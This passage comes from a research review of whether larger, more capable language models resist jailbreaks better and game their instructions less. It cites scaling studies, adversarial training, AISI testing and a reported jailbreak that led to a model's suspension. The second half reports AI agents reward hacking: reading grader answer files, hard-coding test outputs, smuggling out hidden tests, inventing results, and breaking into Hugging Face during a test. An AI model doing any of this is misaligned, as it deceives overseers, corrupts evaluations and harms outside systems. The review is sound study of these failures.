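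| Smaller → larger model | Direct requests | Elaborate attack A | Elaborate attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2, 1.6 → 12 billion | 76% → 19% | 66% → 86% | 80% → 94% |
| SmolLM2, 0.36 → 1.7 billion | 53% → 44% | 34% → 61% | 6% → 39% |
| Gemma 3, 0.27 → 1 billion | 13% → 23% | 0% → 87% | 0% → 93% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 → 3 billion | 21% → 27% | 30% → 10% | 47% → 89% |

Attack B worked more often on the larger model in all four families, and attack A did so in all but Llama 3.2. The results for direct requests are mixed. The clearest improvement came with the jump to 12 billion parameters. The larger StableLM model was also safer on average, complying in 51% of all tests, compared with 68% for the smaller one.

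The smallest Gemma model's two scores of zero don't mean that it recognised the attacks. Wang and colleagues also measured how relevant each reply was to what the attacker wanted, and the families that best resisted complex attacks gave the least relevant replies. A MobiLlama model with half a billion parameters complied with 53% of direct requests but only 1% of the time under a multi-turn attack, apparently because it couldn't follow the conversation.

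A success rate also doesn't measure how much damage a jailbreak could do. When weak models were jailbroken, their answers often repeated vague phrases and left out the details an attacker would need. A larger model could be jailbroken half as often and still do more harm.

### Competing goals and gaps in safety training

In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two causes of jailbreaks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) summarises them as competing objectives and failures of generalisation. Both help to explain why a more capable model isn't automatically safer.

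The competing objectives arise because one model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak makes them conflict. The chatbot can't both follow the instruction to write the crime scene and refuse it. The outcome depends on which behaviour training has made stronger in that situation. A larger model understands harmful content better but also follows instructions better, so scale doesn't settle the conflict. Writing the scene is an alignment failure in the terms used earlier, because the model could have refused.

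The generalisation problem arises because pre-training exposes a model to a vast range of languages, styles and formats, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples. The model may therefore understand and answer kinds of request that its safety training never covered. As pre-training grows, the model understands more kinds of request, and more of them fall outside its safety training unless developers extend that training to match. A finding by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. Large models are often vulnerable in languages that safety training neglected, but small ones were extremely hard to jailbreak in those languages, mainly because they barely understood them.

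How developers train a model can matter more than how large it is. MiniCPM-2B comes in two versions of the same size. Both learned from examples of good answers, but one was then trained further on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one. Wang and colleagues found that this extra stage raised the average attack success rate from 42% to 61% and compliance with direct requests from 19% to 46%. Most of the similar pairs of models they compared changed in the same direction. This would fit the idea of competing objectives if the preference data rewarded helpful answers more than refusals, but the comparison can't establish that.

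### What size did on its own

The most careful test of the effect of size is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). It covers Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. The Qwen2.5 models are newer and were trained on 18 trillion tokens, but their developers disclosed less about the training.

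In most of their experiments, Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers that chose between two labels, which avoided the problem that nobody can define "harmful" output exactly. The six tasks were to say whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, whether a chatbot's response was helpful, whether it was harmless, whether two passwords matched and whether one word was longer than another. An attack succeeded if it made the model mislabel an example it had previously labelled correctly, so mistakes the model already made didn't count as vulnerability to attack. The researchers used three automated attacks, the simplest of which was random.

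Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, a strong attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Larger models were no more resistant on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help with film reviews and harmlessness but not with spam, and it had no obvious effect on helpfulness.

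In the study's one test of open-ended answers, Howe and colleagues found harmful questions that each chat version of Qwen2.5 refused, then checked whether it still refused them under attack. The result was more encouraging than in the other tests, as every increase in size made the models more robust. The researchers think this is because the chat versions, unlike the classifiers, had already been through safety training, and larger models learn more from it.

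Earlier findings were also mixed. According to Howe and colleagues, a 2022 study found that larger models were somewhat harder for human testers to break, but it compared only three sizes. A 2024 study found a type of attack that often worked better against larger models.

### What adversarial training added

Developers can also train a model on the attacks that beat it, which is called adversarial training. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of a classifier, added 200 of the attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data.

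Adversarial training worked much more reliably than adding parameters. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further training brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth as much computation as pre-training succeeded half the time against Pythia models. After adversarial training that used only 0.001% as much computation as pre-training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

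Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall. Where a large model was more robust than a small one at the start, the training preserved its lead but didn't increase it.

Real attackers won't limit themselves to the attacks a developer trained on, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models against unfamiliar ones. Models of all sizes that had trained against a strong attack could resist a weaker one. When the researchers altered the strong attack slightly, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model could reliably withstand a more drastic alteration, though the researchers ran that test only once per model because it was expensive. These results give some support to Branwen's expectation that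 scale would improve generalisation, but the advantage of larger models extended only to attacks close to those they had trained on.

### Attackers can scale too

Attackers also benefit from more compute. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rose smoothly as they ran an attack for longer, whether or not the model had undergone adversarial training. Larger models take more compute to attack, if only because the attacker has to run the model repeatedly. Larger Qwen2.5 models needed about as many attempts as smaller ones, so only the compute per attempt increased, but larger Pythia models also needed more attempts.

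To compare the two sides, the researchers asked how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the relationship is roughly

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computation, $D$ is the defender's, and $k$ and $s$ are constants fitted to the results. The researchers found that $s$ was below 1 for every size of model. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent a hundred times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. Attackers therefore gain ground when both sides double their spending.

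Larger models helped the defender, however, because attacking them took more compute for any given amount of adversarial training. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This is the best evidence so far that scale could help defenders in the long run, but the prediction extends the trend well beyond the models tested, the largest of which had about 12 billion parameters. It also assumes that attack methods stay the same, whereas attackers can use stronger models to look for weaknesses. On the other hand, Howe and colleagues note that more efficient adversarial training methods already exist and could favour the defender.

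Their comparison also doesn't fully account for attackers reusing jailbreaks. In these experiments the attacker had to start again with each example, whereas the defender could train the model once and benefit every time. A jailbreak that works on many requests reverses this advantage, because one person can find it and thousands can reuse it.

### What a correlation across models can show

Studies that compare many finished models often report a rank correlation between size and attack success. It ranges from −1, if larger models are always harder to break, to +1, if they are always easier to break. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.11 for their 59 small models, which could easily be due to chance. Niloy and Rahaman found a correlation of −0.64 across seven open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five companies, but this wasn't statistically significant either (p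 = 0.12).

These results are compatible despite their opposite signs. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −0.64 among seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to +0.2. That range includes a very large benefit from size, no benefit and slight harm. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but their sample is too small to support that, because a study of seven models can miss even a strong relationship.

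The same calculation for the 59 small models gives an interval from about −0.15 to +0.35. This makes a large average benefit unlikely, at least below 5 billion parameters, although many of the models are closely related, so the true uncertainty is greater. The average also combines effects that partly cancel out. For elaborate attacks A and B in the table above, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, both statistically significant. Wang and colleagues found that models with more training data were better at resisting direct requests and some simple attacks, but not the more advanced ones.

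Models of similar size often differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In Niloy and Rahaman's test, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model gave at least partly harmful replies to 62% of the prompts, compared with 29% for a Qwen model of the same size and 17% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Size can't account for most of that difference, so the companies' training methods and data probably do.

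These percentages are provisional. The judge that graded the replies was one of the seven models, and nobody has yet validated its grades against human ones. It rated only 2.6% of replies fully harmful. With an earlier judge, which looked for standard refusal phrases, Llama 3.1 had appeared more than twice as easy to jailbreak as Llama 3. The gap almost disappeared with the new judge, partly because the old one recognised refusals written with straight apostrophes but missed those with curly ones.

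### The systems people use

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one in every system tested. The forbidden information these attacks produced was almost as accurate as answers from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

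Some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. The report compares two systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Testers attacked both with requests related to biological misuse, including weapons. An expert jailbroke the earlier system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack.

AISI attributes the improvement to better safety training, automated monitoring of conversations and faster fixes for known weaknesses. It found little sign that general ability helped. Models' scores on a test of advanced science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097). The effort and money a company put into defence seemed to matter most.

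Progress was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. On others, jailbreaking took hours for biological misuse but much less time for other subjects. The seven-hour figure therefore applies only to one well-defended subject on one system.

The time experts need to find a jailbreak may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that had generated universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A defence that takes a human expert a day to defeat may hold up less well against a program that can search continuously.

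Outside tests in 2026 still found improvement in leading models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran automated attacks with 7,826 harmful goals and used three judge models to check each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed, whereas they had drawn at least partly harmful replies 62% of the time in Niloy and Rahaman's study of smaller models. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Most of the successful attacks on Anthropic's models adapted to the model's replies, which is consistent with safety training covering familiar tricks better than new ones.

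### The model and the safeguards around it

A product can refuse a request even if its underlying model would have answered. Many companies use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. A test of Fable 5 therefore measures the safeguards as much as the model.

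Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the extra refusals would frustrate users. It also launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and refined the filter later. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

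A more capable model can weaken this kind of protection. If the model can process a language or format that a smaller monitoring system can't, an attacker may be able to use it to hold a conversation that the monitor can't interpret. AISI gives this as one reason a more capable system may be easier to attack unless its developer also improves the defences. This is the coverage gap from the 2023 diagnosis, but between a model and its monitor instead of between two stages of one model's training.

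### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government's letter didn't specify the national security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, said the company understood the concern to be a method of jailbreaking the model. At the end of June, Anthropic said the order had come after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing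 how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic disputed how serious this was. When it repeated the tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It also argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but an attack can indeed get past a safeguard without giving the attacker anything new.

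There is no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for jailbreaks and asked for criticism of it. The scale is based on how much an attack adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic considers the Amazon method minor by these standards. A universal jailbreak would be far more serious, but testers had not found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, although the company, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing it before launch.

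Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier, which blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic didn't need to train a larger model, and it didn't claim that the classifier would stop other attacks. It considers full resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any AI model, and it expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

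### Verdicts on the predictions

None of the forecasters discussed earlier gave a date or target for jailbreaks. Branwen expected larger-scale training to make models more robust but didn't say which attacks would fail, so his forecast is too vague to score. Sutskever's promise about human feedback concerned hallucination, so it would be unfair to score it as a jailbreak prediction. The three general claims about scale are easier to judge, provided that making models harder to jailbreak is judged separately from eliminating jailbreaks.

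| Claim | Harder to break? | Cured? |
|---|---|---|
| Same-recipe: a larger model with unchanged training | Held in part | No |
| Next-generation: more capable models, by any method | Held in part | No |
| Eventual-fix: better training plus separate safeguards | Held for the best-defended systems | No |

The same-recipe claim is partly right, because whether it holds depends on the recipe. Adding parameters doesn't reliably help when the training includes little or nothing about safety, but larger models often benefit more from safety training when they get it, as the chat versions of Qwen2.5 did. Even then, the larger model may be better at following an elaborate attack.

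The next-generation claim is right that some leading products have become harder to jailbreak, but wrong about why. Systems released only months apart have differed greatly in how long an expert takes to jailbreak them, and general ability has explained little of the difference between models. A company that releases a more capable model without improving its defences can't assume it will be harder to jailbreak.

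The claim that jailbreaks would eventually be fixed has the best record, but much of the protection comes from the product rather than the model. This matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can run it without the product's separate classifiers. AISI found that users can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

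## Do more capable models game their instructions less?

More capable models do not reliably game their instructions less. They often cheat less on tasks they have learned to do honestly, but a flagship model released in June 2026 had the highest cheating rate that its independent testers had found in any public model. A model's training seems to matter more than its capability.

### Why understanding an instruction isn't enough

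Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the designer would have rejected if they had seen it. A model that understands a request may therefore still not do what the user meant, though the optimistic argument assumes it will.

Suppose a model attempts a programming exercise eight times during training. One attempt produces a working program. Two produce programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without calculating anything. The other five fail. The three that pass all get full marks, so the algorithm reinforces cheating twice as much as honest work. This can happen even if the model understands the exercise. A better grasp of programming might help it find the honest solution more often, but might also help it work out what the tests check.

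Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as a problem of compression. People want many things from an answer, and training reduces these to a single score, so very different answers can score the same. Human feedback can favour an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. If an automatic grader checks only the final answer, a lucky guess with an invented justification can score as high as a valid proof. Training then tends towards whichever is easier to produce, much as ordinary test scoring rewards guessing.

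The survey predicts that this problem will get worse as models become more capable. The experiments support that prediction in some conditions and contradict it in others.

### Larger agents and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then scored the agents on what the designers wanted. Depending on the task, the largest agents had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

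In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned more of the flawed reward but less of the true reward. In four of those five, the decline was sudden. Agents behaved acceptably up to a certain size, above which they learned a different strategy.

One such case involved cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the agent for a high average speed. Small agents let the cars they controlled merge, which briefly slowed the other traffic. Larger ones stopped those cars on the slip road, which kept the average speed higher. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 100 km/h, and one more car would slow everybody to 90 km/h by merging. If it merges, the average speed is 90 km/h. If it stays still, its passenger never arrives, but the average is about 95 km/h because the other 20 cars keep travelling at 100 km/h.

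Greater ability did no harm in the other four cases. In one version of Riverraid, the flawed reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents flew more skilfully and scored more points. The pandemic result is also debatable. Larger agents imposed restrictions before infections had visibly risen, which was good for health and the economy. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward included political cost, which the flawed one left out.

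Like the robot arm that flipped the Lego block, these agents had no information about what people wanted except the reward. The experiment therefore shows what happens when agents become more capable without any understanding of what people want, an understanding that language models may have.

### A reward that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the problem in language models. Training with human feedback usually relies on a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Gao and colleagues examined how training a language model against those predictions for too long affects the real quality of its answers.

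Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those comparisons and served as the proxy, an imperfect measure of the gold score. The researchers then optimised a language model to raise its proxy score and tracked its gold score.

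They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The alternative was reinforcement learning. The gold score $R$ followed a different formula in each case:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\,\log d)$$

The researchers set $R$ to zero for the average answer of the original language model. The distance $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from the original ones. (It is the square root of a standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence.) The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gains, and $\beta$ governs the effect that eventually reverses them. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $d$ depends only on $n$:

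$$d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This example uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, chosen only for illustration. With ten answers to choose from, $d^2$ is $2.30 - 0.90 = 1.40$, so $d$ is 1.18 and the gold score is $1.18 \times (1 - 0.25 \times 1.18)$, or about 0.83. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for a smaller $\beta$.

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gold score, $\beta = 0.25$ | Gold score, $\beta = 0.20$ |
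|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

In the third column, quality peaks at about 150 answers, and by 60,000 a third of the gain is gone. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the model was still improving.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in all its training examples, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, so it correctly predicted results outside the data used to choose it.

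Enlarging the proxy reduced gaming more than enlarging the language model did. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ (last column), so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped. But when the language model grew from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same $d$, and the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed. The larger model gave better answers from the start but exploited the proxy about as much. The evidence is weak because only two sizes were tested, but this is one of the few experiments in which the size of the language model was almost the only difference.

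*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. With these methods, smaller models relied more on simple cues such as length, which suggests that size helps somewhat.

A later result limits what a bigger reward model can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved under simplified conditions that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

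$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the limit stops rising however much further developers optimise. Data raises the limit very slowly. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, and ten times as many would raise it by only about 9%.

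The limit holds however good the reward model is. But the proof assumes that the original model's choice of answer is unrelated to what people want, and that the reward for one answer gives no information about the reward for any other. Anyone who expects understanding to help would reject both assumptions. Yet the experiments used pre-trained language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as reward models, and the results closely fitted the predicted pattern. At least at those sizes, whatever the models already knew about people did not remove the need for more comparisons.

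### Coding agents with tests they can see

Recent studies mostly use coding agents, which write programs, run them and revise them.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reported the most encouraging trend in *SpecBench*. The benchmark's 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. An agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. In a database task, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering results separately, while a hidden test would require all three in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both sets.

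The study measures the gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. An agent that passes all the visible tests but only two-thirds of the hidden ones has a gap of 33 percentage points. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had gaps above zero.

The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on those above 25,000 lines. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

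But a gap can come from incompetence as well as cheating. One agent plainly cheated by producing a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their answers instead of a working compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Another agent might build each database feature in good faith but fail to make the features work together. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, but the second is a capability failure, which should become rarer as models improve. Their result is good evidence that stronger models build what the user asked for more often, but weaker evidence that they have less tendency to cheat.

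*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested for cheating more directly. It gave models 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained the tests, which the models could read or edit. A language model judged whether each solution was an honest attempt, and people reviewed suspicious cases. The study first appeared in November 2025, and its May 2026 version compares ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

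It found no significant trend over time across all the models. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stood out for cheating on ordinary problems, and its successors did so less. The researchers warn that this decline may not reflect a weaker tendency to cheat. Because the set of problems is fixed, better models can solve more of them honestly, and cheating may have moved to harder problems.

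OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents gamed the tests at a much higher rate on the set's nine faulty problems, where an honest solution could fail. Some of these problems accepted only one of several correct answers, and others had tests that contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's agent, running GPT-5, wrote the expected answers into its program on 1 of the 145 sound problems and 4 of the 9 faulty ones. Anthropic's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on 3 of the 145 and 3 of the 9. Nine problems are too few to compare the two companies.

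### What reinforcement learning changes

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models about equally good at the tasks differed greatly in how much they cheated. He gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as analysing a server log or training a small prediction model, which they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. Software logged every command, so he could record cheating separately from success.

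In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its folder, found one where the grader stored the answers, and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task properly.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
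| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, so general ability can't explain why o3 cheated in about one run in eight and Opus in none on the standard tasks.

The comparison between the two DeepSeek models comes closest to isolating the cause. They have the same design, the same 671 billion parameters and the same pre-training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of runs (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%) and V3 in 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero cheated more in all four families of task. The comparison rules out size as the explanation for the difference,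 but Thaman does not present it as a clean experiment, because the two post-training processes differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested the same idea in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In a customer service setting, the model had to send each customer a link for rating its performance, and leaving out the link more often for angry customers counted as gaming. In a data-entry setting, one of the files to summarise was empty, and a model could get credit by inventing a summary.

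The paper compares four pairs of models. The second model in each pair is the first after further training, mostly reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Developers use many coding exercises in this kind of training, so the models may have learned to game tasks there. Anthropic, for example, attributed some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on code to training that had rewarded the cheating.

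The increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, a relative of R1-Zero, was 56%, far less than the 23-fold difference that Thaman found between V3 and R1-Zero. The size of the effect evidently depends on the tasks and on the rest of the training. Ability also explains some of the increase, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat.

More reasoning did not solve the problem either. The paper compares low and high reasoning effort for six models, and all six gamed their tasks more overall at high effort, though the difference was within the margin of error for three. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. If gaming came from hasty misreading, longer reasoning should have reduced it more consistently.

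The models' written reasoning is further evidence that they didn't misread their instructions. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the cheating runs by models that showed their reasoning included an explicit justification. When R1-Zero invented performance figures for a prediction model it hadn't trained, it described this in its reasoning as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Written reasoning doesn't always accurately explain an output, but in this case it identified both the real task and the shortcut.

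### Judges that cheating can fool

Larger reward models might also reduce gaming by giving fewer high scores to bad answers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters on 967 pairs of answers. Each pair had one good answer and one that looked convincing but had a specific flaw, such as an unsupported legal authority or a missing caveat. Choosing at random would favor the good answer half the time.

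The smallest model preferred the good answer in 67.5% of pairs and the largest in 79.9%. But the best score, 84.1%, came from a model with 8 billion parameters, and another model of that size scored only 71.8%. A model with 3 billion parameters also beat the largest one.

Two of the eight models belong to the same family, InternLM2. The average score rose from 70.0% at 1.8 billion parameters to 79.9% at 20 billion, which suggests that size helps when other things are similar. But the larger model did worse on two of the three kinds of false or unsupported authority, scoring 79% on one of them compared with 96% for the smaller model.

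Liu and colleagues got a bigger improvement without adding parameters or retraining. A reward model scores an answer by weighting each part of its internal representation of that answer. They used examples that had fooled the model to find patterns associated with bad answers, and removed the influence of those patterns on the score. On the types of flaw they targeted, the rate at which the model preferred the good answer rose by an average of 21 points. The method offers little protection against flaws that nobody has identified.

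### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how often a model needs to cheat. Let $h$ be the share of tasks that a model solves honestly, and $g$ the share of the remaining tasks on which it cheats. If it cheats only when it has no honest solution, the overall rate of cheating is

$$G = (1-h)\,g$$

which has the same form as the calculation of wrong answers from accuracy and hallucination rate. An invented example shows how misleading the overall rate can be.

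| Invented model and test | Solved honestly | Cheating on the rest | Overall cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, original test | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| New model, original test | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| New model, harder test | 50% | 30% | 15% |

The new model is three times as likely as the old model to cheat when it can't find an honest solution, even though its overall cheating rate on the original test fell from 5% to 3% of tasks. On the harder test, it cheats three times as often as the old model did on the original test.

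The decline in *EvilGenie* may conceal this, as Gabor and colleagues acknowledge. Thaman tested the effect of difficulty by making his tasks harder without adding new shortcuts. The typical honest solution grew from 12 steps to 23, and cheating increased in all 13 models. Even Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated in 1.2% and 1.8% of runs. Those two increases could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain an increase in all 13 models. The longer tasks in *SpecBench* probably had a similar effect.

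The formula leaves out cheating by models that could have done the task honestly, as o3 could have with the server log. In those cases, the type of training matters more than the task's difficulty. Training also helps explain why newer models can cheat either more or less than their predecessors. A developer that adds reinforcement learning without closing the loopholes in its training exercises will tend to release a model that cheats more, while one that penalises cheating may release a more capable and more honest model.

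The studies also measure different things. *SpecBench* counts unfinished work along with deliberate shortcuts, *EvilGenie* is designed to exclude honest failures, and Thaman records cheating even when the final answer is right. A stronger model could improve on *SpecBench*'s measure and get worse on Thaman's.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, urge caution about research of this kind. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025 and rates the evidence for reward hacking as only "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that reward hacking occurs. They found that reward hacking was rare in the studies reviewed and that nobody had confirmed that it emerges under natural conditions. Many of the tests above do place a shortcut where a model is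 likely to find it. Thaman defends his setup by arguing that widely used coding benchmarks also leave test files within a model's reach.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

The clearest case of gaming at the frontier came from a test designed to measure ability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

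In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

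METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Buntz (2026) reports the other two results in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

| How METR treated cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are for the same model on the same tests. Leaving out the cheating runs did not produce a reliable estimate, because it removed most of the information about several of the longest tasks. METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research work.

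This result addresses part of the criticism by Uuk and colleagues, because METR designed its tasks to measure ability, not to tempt models into cheating. However, METR notes that the wording of its prompts may affect how often models cheat, and the measured rate depends on how well cheating is detected. OpenAI also had to approve the published summary, but it had little reason to exaggerate the problem, and in its own documentation for the model, it acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results.

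The following month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, as OpenAI later confirmed.

### Verdicts on the predictions

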